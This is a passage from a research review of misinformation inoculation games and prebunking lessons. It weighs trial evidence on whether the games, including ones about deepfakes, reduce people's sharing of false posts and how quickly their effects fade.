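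Players' willingness to share false posts was not significantly lower than the control group's in any single trial, despite the paper's title. When the researchers combined the three trials, they found a small reduction for the hero version (d = 0.13) and no significant reduction for the villain version. Sharing discernment, the gap between willingness to share true posts and false ones, improved more, by 0.34 for the hero version and 0.11 for the villain version. In the third and largest trial, this gap was 0.58 points wider among hero players than in the control group, and 0.49 points of that came from greater willingness to share true posts.

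Appel and colleagues warn that players may not really have wanted to share more true posts. Most people rated the false posts very low even without playing, so players had little room to go lower. Players who wanted to show that they now saw a bigger difference between true and false posts could only rate the true ones higher.

The hero version improved sharing discernment significantly more than the villain version in two of the three trials. This may be because resisting misinformation is closer to what an ordinary social media user might do. But the researchers adapted the villain version from the hero version, so the villain version may just be less clear. Players also take the villain's role in *Harmony Square* and *Cat Park*, and both games made people less willing to share misleading posts.

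*Gali Fakta*, an Indonesian game, also gives players a hero's role. In a simulated family group chat, they protect relatives from hoaxes, such as a fake account that uses a musician's name to ask for money. The designers avoided the villain's role partly because Indonesia has laws against spreading false information. In *Playing Gali Fakta inoculates Indonesian participants against false information* (Facciani, Apriliawati and Weninger, 2024), 1,006 people played either this game or *Tetris* and then rated seven true and seven false headlines.

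*Gali Fakta* players were about 0.2 points less willing to share the false headlines, on a five-point scale. They were not significantly less willing to share the true ones, and their sharing discernment was better. This is one of the more convincing results because the researchers chose headlines then circulating on Indonesian social media instead of writing their own to match the lessons.

Two other trials compared a game with both *Tetris* and a set of graphics. In *Towards psychological herd immunity* (2021), Basol, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested *Go Viral!* with 1,777 people in English, French and German. Participants rated nine true and nine false posts about Covid-19. After playing, they considered even the true posts more manipulative, but said they were no less willing to share them.

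*Game-based inoculation versus graphic-based inoculation to combat misinformation* (Hu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a five-minute game, played on the Chinese platform WeChat, in which players gain followers by spreading misinformation. The 180 participants were mostly university students. They rated five true and five false posts at each stage of the trial, with new false posts each time.

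The table shows how each game affected willingness to share immediately after play. The comparison group is *Tetris* players for most games, the placebo group for *Find the Fake* and the control group for *Bad Vaxx*. Figures are effect sizes unless given in points, and a minus sign means players were less willing to share.

| Game | People in the trial | False or misleading posts | True or ordinary posts |
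|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | 681 | −0.28 (real), −0.27 (invented) | Not tested |
| *Cat Park* | 380 | −0.54 | Not tested |
| *Go Viral!* | 1,777 | −0.15 | No significant change |
| Chinese WeChat game | 180 | −0.82 | No significant change |
| *Find the Fake*, long version | 2,851 (both versions) | −0.30 | No significant change |
| *Find the Fake*, short version | 2,851 (both versions) | −0.33 | −0.26 |
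| *Gali Fakta* | 1,006 | About −0.2 points out of 5 | No significant change |
| *Bad Vaxx*, hero version | 2,326 (both versions) | −0.13 | +0.21 |
| *Bad Vaxx*, villain version | 2,326 (both versions) | No significant change | No significant change |

The two largest effects come from the two smallest trials, where chance has more influence. The Chinese result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.21 to 1.42. The significant effects in the larger trials are mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3, which is probably a better guide to what a new game could achieve.

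Only the short version of *Find the Fake* made people significantly less willing to share true posts. This is reassuring because players of these games often become more suspicious of true news, but the other trials don't rule out a small drop in willingness.

School pupils have shown similar gains. Barzilai, Mor-Hagani and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Is Contagious*, tested a game of that name that teaches ways to check information and shows the social effects of sharing it. In two studies, with 84 and 131 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils, those who played it had better sharing discernment than those who played a language game. The gains came mainly from higher ratings of accurate messages in the first study and lower ratings of inaccurate messages in the second.

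### What a game adds to an infographic

A game costs more to make than an infographic and takes longer to play than an infographic takes to read, so it is worth the extra effort only if it changes people's sharing decisions more or reaches people who would ignore an infographic.

The clearest evidence for games comes from Jordan. People who played the long version of *Find the Fake* scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on sharing discernment than those who read the infographics. The infographics had no reliable effect on sharing compared with the placebo. The short version made people less willing to share the misleading headline than the infographics did, but did not significantly improve sharing discernment.

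The other two comparisons are less clear. In the Chinese trial, people who saw the graphics were also less willing to share false posts than the *Tetris* group (d = 0.60), and the game's advantage over the graphics was not significant. With 60 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. The much larger *Go Viral!* trial also found no significant difference in sharing between players and people who read infographics from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Players became better than readers at recognising manipulative posts, but they also became more suspicious of true ones.

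The long game's advantage in Jordan may come from practice, feedback or extra time rather than from the points and badges. People who played it judged a series of messages and learned after each one whether they were right. The infographics group only read advice and answered questions that checked their attention, not their understanding. They also spent a median of four minutes on their lesson, compared with ten for the long game. A plain quiz with the same messages and feedback might have worked just as well, but the researchers did not test one.

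A later experiment with *Misinformation Is Contagious* also suggests that practice is the useful part. In *Learning to Evaluate (Mis)information in an Online Game* (Barzilai and Stadtler, 2025), 132 pupils played different versions of the game. Practising ways to check information improved their sharing discernment, but explanations of the types of misinformation in the game did not. In the deepfake experiment, however, practice without explanations seemed to teach players little. What players need may depend on the task, because a pupil who has practised looking for a second source can use the same method on any topic.

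People also seem to like games more than infographics. In Jordan, people who played either version were more willing to recommend the chatbot than those who read the infographics. In the *Go Viral!* trial, players rated their willingness to share the game on social media at 3.95 out of 7, compared with 3.58 for readers of the infographics. If people acted on these answers, a game could reach more people without further advertising.

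However, a longer lesson gives people more time to drop out. In Jordan, people were about 11 percentage points more likely to finish the infographics than the long game. An organisation choosing between the two formats would need to consider how many people drop out as well as how much each format helps those who finish.

### Trials that found no benefit

In *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India*, Harjani, Basol and colleagues (2023) tested an inoculation game with 757 people in north India. The game did not significantly change how reliable people considered messages containing misinformation, how confident they were in their judgements, or how willing they were to share them. The main results concern misleading messages, so they don't show whether the game changed people's willingness to share true ones.

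Harjani and colleagues point to the difficulty of adapting a game to another culture and running a trial in rural areas. According to Facciani and colleagues, they also suggested that an online game could be less effective for people with limited experience of digital technology. These explanations are plausible, and the games in Jordan and Indonesia had some success outside Western countries. But the Jordanian participants had responded to an advertisement for a game, and the Indonesian participants belonged to an online survey panel. Neither trial shows that a game would work for people who rarely use online services.

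A trial in Australia also found no benefit, but it did not measure sharing. In *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians*, Vasiliadis, Cook and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 198 people to play an Arabic version of *Cranky Uncle – Vaccine* or watch a video about climate change. The game did not significantly improve vaccine attitudes, trust in institutions, or the ability to tell vaccine facts from fallacies, straight afterwards or three weeks later.

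This result makes a change in sharing less likely, because players who don't get better at recognising false claims have less reason to avoid sharing them. A small benefit is still possible, because the sample was too small to detect subtle effects and 26 people dropped out of the game group before or during play, compared with three from the video group.

The overall evidence on false posts is also weaker than the evidence from the successful trials alone. Dugas and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis of inoculation by Lu and colleagues, which covered games and other formats. Inoculation made people more willing to share accurate information (d = 0.18). The estimated reduction in their willingness to share misinformation was larger (d = 0.35) but not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A larger effect can be less certain than a smaller one if results vary more between studies.

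In all these trials, researchers tested a game that they or their colleagues had developed or adapted. The null results from India and Australia show that developers do publish disappointing findings, but independent tests of sharing would still be valuable, because those of *Bad News* were less favourable to the game than its developers' own studies.

### Why a survey answer changes more easily than a habit

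In most of these trials, players were asked about sharing within minutes of the game. The *Go Viral!* researchers also questioned 606 of their British participants a week later. Those who had played the game still rated false posts as more manipulative than *Tetris* players did (d = 0.30), but they were no longer less willing to share them. In the Chinese trial, the effect on sharing lasted at least two weeks for both the game and the graphics. Because these results conflict, it is unclear how soon players need a reminder.

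The test posts also tend to use the techniques that the game teaches, as every post in the *Harmony Square* and *Cat Park* trials did. A false post on social media may be a plain statement with no emotional language or fake expert. In the third *Bad Vaxx* trial, players chose the right technique for 53% of posts, compared with 47% in the control group, but they did not become significantly better at telling true claims from false ones overall.

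Researchers also draw people's attention to accuracy, which social media does not. Participants in the Chinese trial saw one post at a time and judged whether it was accurate before saying whether they would share it. *Go Viral!* players first rated how manipulative each post was. Someone who has just called a post manipulative would look inconsistent if they then said they would share it.

Small changes in the average can also come from people who would not have shared the post anyway. In Jordan, the long-game group rated their likelihood of sharing the misleading headline 0.22 points lower than the infographics group. The same gap would appear if 22 of every 100 people in the long-game group answered "very unlikely" instead of "unlikely". None of those 22 would have intended to share the headline with either answer. Researchers could check this by reporting how many people in each group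 chose "likely" or "very likely".

A lesson about accuracy may also leave people's reasons for sharing unchanged. The pupils who played *Misinformation Is Contagious* made better choices about particular messages, but the game did not change their stated attitudes towards sharing misinformation. Barzilai and colleagues found that sharing discernment improved at least partly because pupils judged accuracy better. Judging accuracy better helps pupils who would share a false message by mistake more than those who would share it knowingly.

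## Does the effect reach what people share outside the game?

No published study appears to have tracked what people share on their own accounts after playing a game about deepfakes or misleading charts. The closest evidence comes from a quiz about fake accounts, short videos that ran as advertisements, and experiments in imitation social media feeds. People shared less in some of these studies, but the drop was not limited to false posts.

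### Four steps between a skill and a share

A player who has learned to notice a wrong reflection can use that skill to keep a deepfake from spreading only if they come across one, pause to ask whether it is real, recognise that it isn't, and care enough not to share it. The game that Geissler and colleagues tested, in which players click on the error, gives practice only in recognition.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, describe a similar chain of conditions for any lesson about misinformation. Only some people share misinformation, and only some of those do so by mistake. They must be willing to watch a video or play a game, and pay enough attention to learn from it. They then have to come across misinformation before the effect fades, and it has to be something they would otherwise have shared. If half of the remaining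 people met each of these six conditions, only one in 64 would share less.

A worked example shows how much a gain in accuracy might matter. The sharing rates are invented, but the accuracy figures come from the main experiment by Geissler and colleagues. Suppose people see 100 deepfakes, and share 10% of those they believe and 4% of those they recognise as fake. Without a lesson, they recognise 61.3 and believe 38.7, so they share about 2.5 of those they recognise and 3.9 of those they believe, or 6.3 in total.

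That calculation assumes people check every picture, as they had to in the experiment. The last column of the table shows the result if they check only one in three and believe the rest.

| Accuracy when checking | Shares per 100 deepfakes, checking all | Shares per 100 deepfakes, checking one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 61.3% (no lesson) | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 65.7% (game) | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 74.3% (text with pictures) | 5.5 | 8.5 |
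| 100% (perfect recognition) | 4.0 | 8.0 |

If *k* is the fraction of deepfakes that people check and *a* is their accuracy on those, they share 10 − 6*ka* of every 100 deepfakes. The game prevents about one share per 400 deepfakes if people check all of them, and fewer than one per 1,000 if they check a third. At that lower rate of checking, even perfect accuracy would leave eight shares per 100, because most deepfakes would go unchecked.

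Persuading people to check more often could reduce the sharing of deepfakes more than improving their accuracy would. If people without a lesson checked half of the deepfakes instead of a third, they would share 8.2 of every 100, compared with 8.5 for people who had the best written lesson but still checked only a third.

Real rates will differ, and it is pessimistic to assume that people believe every picture they don't check, since some fakes look wrong at a glance. But the ratio between the two invented sharing rates is realistic for survey answers. Participants in the deepfake experiment said they would share 24% of the deepfakes they thought were real and 9% of those they recognised as fake.

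### How well survey answers predict real sharing

Most trials of games ask people what they would share, so it matters how closely those answers match what people actually share. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, asked 993 Americans whether they would consider sharing political headlines, half of them false. The researchers then counted how often Twitter users had posted or retweeted each headline between 2016 and early 2019.

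Headlines that more people said they would share also had more shares on Twitter. The correlation was 0.47 across 68 headlines in the paper's main analysis, though its abstract gives 0.44. Survey answers therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in Twitter shares, measured on a logarithmic scale. A headline typically had about ten times as many shares as another if the percentage of people who said they would share it was 17 points higher.

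Survey answers about sharing are useful for predicting which headlines will spread, but a game that changes those answers doesn't necessarily change behaviour. Suppose 40% of people say they would share a headline about a celebrity and 20% say they would share one about taxes, and the headlines get 1,000 and 100 real shares. After a game, the survey figures fall to 30% and 10%. The survey still correctly predicts that the celebrity headline will spread further, even if the number of real shares doesn't change.

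Mosleh and colleagues also warn that a lesson could change what people say in a survey without changing what they share on Twitter, where they decide in very different circumstances. Their study compared headlines rather than individuals, so they couldn't check whether the people who said they would share a headline were the ones who did.

An earlier study compared people's survey answers with their account activity during the 2016 US election. The correlation between how often people said they tweeted and how often they did was 0.47. For Facebook it was 0.38, and people tended to overestimate how much they shared. People therefore have some idea of their general habits, but the study didn't test whether they can predict what they will do with a particular post or how a lesson will change their behavior.

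The correlation of 0.47 may also be too high for the deepfake experiment and for game trials in which participants answered questions about accuracy or manipulation before questions about sharing. Mosleh and colleagues left out several of their own experiments because they had asked the questions in that order.

### Sharing in imitation feeds

Researchers can get closer to real behaviour by building an imitation feed and recording which buttons people press. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 British adults 30 posts from real platforms, half of them misinformation. Some of the false posts contained doctored photographs, including one of a politician wearing military medals. One group first read a warning and a checklist for judging a post's source, purpose and accuracy, and whether its pictures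 might have been altered.

The checklist lowered the odds of sharing a misinformation post by 56% (plausible range 15% to 77%) and the odds of sharing a legitimate post by between 32% and 61%. These ranges overlap too much to show clearly that people became better at judging what to share. The results for reactions such as likes, laughter and anger are more encouraging, because people who had read the checklist reacted to 42% fewer misinformation posts but only 21% fewer legitimate ones.

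Sharing is hard to study even in an imitation feed, because people do it so rarely. Participants shared only 1.9% of the misinformation posts they saw, and 84% shared none. The setting was also somewhat artificial, since posts appeared one at a time and the introduction had told everyone that some might be misinformation.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding set of experiments, reported in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. The 3,832 participants scrolled through part of a feed, watched a video of about 90 seconds, and then continued scrolling. The video either explained how posts use emotional language to manipulate people or covered an unrelated subject. Nobody asked participants to look for manipulation afterwards, so they had to remember the lesson and apply it on their own.

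The video did not reduce sharing of emotional posts in the two experiments with real tweets, or in a third where the researchers filled the feed with artificial posts that used several kinds of manipulation, such as personal attacks and scapegoating. Sharing of emotionally manipulative posts fell only in the fourth experiment (d = 0.16), where every post came from a set written to test people on emotional manipulation.

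Wang and colleagues measured how emotional the real tweets were, but an emotional tweet can be honest, and someone who had understood the lesson might have had no reason to avoid sharing it. This objection doesn't apply to the third experiment, because its emotional posts were meant to be manipulative and the video still made no difference. People seem to use a new skill less when the material around them doesn't remind them of it. Someone who has played a deepfake game faces the same difficulty in a feed where most pictures are ordinary photos and jokes.

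Another series of five experiments, by researchers at Cornell and MIT, suggests why people who recognise a trick may not make better decisions. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but not tell true content from false. The researchers suspected that people often overlook accuracy when they use social media. If so, they miss the second step in the chain, which is stopping to check.

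### What players share inside *Fakey*

The game *Fakey* imitates a social media feed and has recorded what thousands of people share in it. Players see real news articles, half from mainstream sources and half from sources that fact-checkers and news organisations have flagged as unreliable. They can share, like or skip an article, or press "Fact Check" if they don't trust it. They earn points for sharing or liking mainstream articles and for fact-checking unreliable ones.

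In *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (2020), Avram, Micallef and colleagues analysed 19 months of play by about 8,600 people, who saw some 120,000 articles. Each article appeared with a random number that supposedly showed how many people had already liked or shared it. The higher the number, the more often players liked or shared unreliable articles and the less often they fact-checked them.

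Avram and colleagues grouped articles by the popularity number displayed with them and compared how often players shared or liked the articles in each group. For unreliable articles, the correlation between the number and this rate was 0.97, which means the rate rose steadily from group to group. It doesn't show how large the rise was, or that the number almost completely determined what players did. For mainstream articles, the correlation was 0.66. Because the numbers were random, they are a convincing cause of the difference between groups, and the results suggest that apparent popularity makes people less likely to stop and check.

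Sharing in *Fakey* is more like answering a quiz question than sending something to friends. Players know the game is about fact-checking, they lose points if they choose badly, and nobody they know will see the article. The analysis also doesn't cover whether players improved over time or changed what they shared on their own accounts.

### What people did on real platforms

In January 2026, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues published *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, which tested a lesson on people using Instagram in their own time. The researchers ran a 19-second video about emotional manipulation as an advertisement, which reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, the researchers asked some users in a poll to identify the manipulation in a made-up headline, with two answers to choose from.

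In the group that had seen the video, 59.6% chose the right answer, compared with 38.2% of the comparison group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%. Users clicked a link to learn more about inoculation after 0.31% of views in the video group and 0.11% in the comparison group, or about two more clicks per 1,000 views. The study did not measure sharing.

The gap in recognition probably overstates what the video taught. The researchers polled only people who had watched at least half of it, about 12% of those it reached, and these people may already have been more interested in the subject. Instagram's advertising system also prevented true random assignment. The gap did not shrink in five months, perhaps because people remembered the lesson unusually well, or perhaps because the groups had differed from the start. The poll contained only a manipulative headline, so we can't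 tell from it whether viewers had become more suspicious of honest ones.

An earlier YouTube campaign, described in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, also measured recognition rather than behaviour. Roozenbeek and colleagues say they couldn't find out whether viewers later watched fewer misleading videos, because social media companies are often unwilling to release such data.

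The researchers therefore turned to Twitter, where they could see what people posted. In two advertising campaigns, they targeted 967,640 accounts, mostly followers of people who had posted something that other users had flagged as misinformation. Half were meant to see a 30-second video about emotional manipulation, and the other half an unrelated video. They found no meaningful change in the emotions people expressed or in the quality of the news sources they linked to. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to an unreliable site.

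This is weak evidence that the video failed, because very few of the targeted people saw it. Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' lists and filled the rest of the audience with similar users. About a quarter of the targeted users watched the video, so at most 7.5% of the accounts in the analysis had seen it, and the researchers didn't know which ones. If each of those people had shared 20% fewer unreliable links, the group's total would have fallen by about 1.5%.

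Studies of real behaviour can easily produce false positives. In the Twitter data, the researchers found statistically significant effects in opposite directions, depending on the length of the periods they compared before and after the campaign. A team that reported only the most favourable period could have claimed that the video worked.

The closest study to a test of real sharing after a game is *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy* (Lees, Banas and colleagues, 2023). In the quiz, players look at eight social media profiles, decide whether each belongs to a real person or a "troll" working for a foreign influence campaign, and read an explanation after each answer. The study followed 505 Twitter users who had posted their scores in autumn 2020, comparing the three weeks before and after.

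After the quiz, these users retweeted about one fewer post per day, a fall of 26% from an average of 3.7. They also wrote 14% fewer tweets of their own, but this could be due to chance. To see whether they had become choosier, the researchers counted retweets of accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by July 2022, a rough sign of an unreliable source. These retweets had averaged 0.148 a day and fell by 0.018, not a significant change. The data are compatible with no fall and with the same 26% fall as for other retweets, and give no sign that people cut back on unreliable accounts in particular.

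The quiz may not have caused the fall in retweeting. The researchers did not assign anyone to take it, and people who post their scores may be unusual. Some may have taken the quiz during a busy spell on Twitter and then gone back to normal. Lees and colleagues found no upward trend in the days before the quiz, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule out other coincidences.

In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 2,847 people to take the quiz or play the video game *Snake*. On average, quiz takers correctly identified 2.62 of four troll accounts, compared with 1.97 for *Snake* players, but only 1.61 of four real accounts, compared with 1.85. They also felt less confident about spotting fake accounts. The researchers think this loss of confidence made the Twitter users more reluctant to retweet other people's posts. Lower confidence fits a fall in all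 retweets better than greater skill does.

### Reasons for sharing that skill does not change

People who recognise a fake may share it anyway. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research suggesting that most people who share misinformation have political motives and very few do so by accident. They also cite a study that found much of this sharing is habitual. Learning to spot wrong reflections in fake images gives a loyal party supporter no reason to avoid sharing an embarrassing picture of an opponent, and someone who shares out of habit may never check the reflections.

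Surveys also suggest that judging accuracy and choosing what to share are partly separate decisions. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019) found a "disconnect" between which headlines 1,015 people thought were accurate and which they intended to share. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, found that inoculation reduced belief in misinformation but had no significant effect on willingness to share it. It suggests that influences other than perceived accuracy may explain the difference.

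The best evidence that people knowingly share deepfakes comes from the experiment by Geissler and colleagues. Participants across all groups recognised about 66% of the deepfakes. Combined with the sharing rates of 9% for deepfakes they recognised and 24% for those they didn't, this suggests that roughly two in five of the deepfakes they would have shared were ones they knew to be fake. Better recognition can't prevent those shares. However, these are survey answers, and they don't show whether people wanted to joke, attack someone or warn their friends.

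How certain people are seems to matter, as well as whether they can recognize a fake. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged whether each video was AI-generated, said how certain they were, and rated how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends. They were right 62.5% of the time and rated their likelihood of sharing at only 2.44 out of 7 on average.

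The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting people's accuracy from their certainty. Greater overconfidence was associated with more willingness to share videos people thought were human-made and less willingness to share those they thought were AI-generated. A game that makes players more certain could therefore reduce sharing of the fakes they catch but increase sharing of the ones they miss. However, the study did not change anyone's certainty, so it can't show that certainty caused the differences in willingness to share.

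Xue and colleagues add that people may knowingly share AI videos as entertainment or to start a discussion, and that the harm depends on what they say about the videos. For example, sending a friend an AI video of a cat playing the piano isn't misleading if the sender says AI made it.

People can also spread a fake without sharing it, because platforms use reactions to decide which posts to show to more people. In McPhedran and colleagues' simulated feed, participants reacted to 14.9% of the misinformation posts but gave a "like" or "love" to only 3.3%. Most of their reactions were of other kinds, such as laughter, sadness or anger. A player who recognises a deepfake and reacts with a laughing face may help it reach someone who believes it.

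### How soon the effect fades

For a game to change what players share, they also have to see a fake while they still remember the lesson. If they remember it for ten days and see one convincing deepfake a month, there is about a one in three chance that they will still remember the lesson when they see the deepfake.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, measured this fading in five experiments with 11,759 people. One experiment tested *Bad News* on 674 people, who rated the reliability of misleading posts. The game had a large effect straight afterwards (d = 0.78). The effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days, when the estimate was 0.24 but the true effect could have been anywhere from about zero to 0.50, or after 29 days.

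The effect of a written lesson about scientific agreement on climate change lasted longer, falling from 0.74 at first to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effects of video lessons could also last about a month. This doesn't prove that people remember what they read better than what they play, because the written lesson prepared readers to resist one misleading petition about one fact, while *Bad News* players learned six techniques and were tested on posts about many subjects.

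Maertens and colleagues also tested "boosters", which repeat or refresh a lesson. Some players received a new version of *Bad News* about ten days after the first, but the results after 29 days were inconclusive. The climate text had a larger effect after 29 days on people who read it twice than on those who read it once (0.48 against 0.28), but the difference could be due to chance. The second reading clearly improved people's memory of the lesson but did not make them more motivated to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, how much people remembered was the best predictor of how long the effect lasted.

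Taking a test after a lesson may help people remember it. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, found that rating posts straight after either a video or a game strengthened people's memory of the lesson, probably because they had to recall and use what they had learned. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, the benefits of a 15-minute misinformation game wore off within two months, but lasted for three months among people who took repeated tests.

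Some of the more optimistic figures are hard to apply to ordinary players, because in many trials the researchers' own test gives participants practice that someone playing at home doesn't get. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says that the effects of inoculation last at least a week, and up to three months or more with brief reminders. Other studies found steep losses without reminders. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites one in which the effect fell from 0.95 to 0.28 within a week.

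Almost all of these results concern how people judge posts. The few follow-ups on sharing, such as those of *Go Viral!* and the Chinese game, rely on survey answers, and their results conflict. Testing people straight after the lesson also does not guarantee a lasting effect. The deepfake experiment included such a test, but the game group still had no significant advantage two weeks later.
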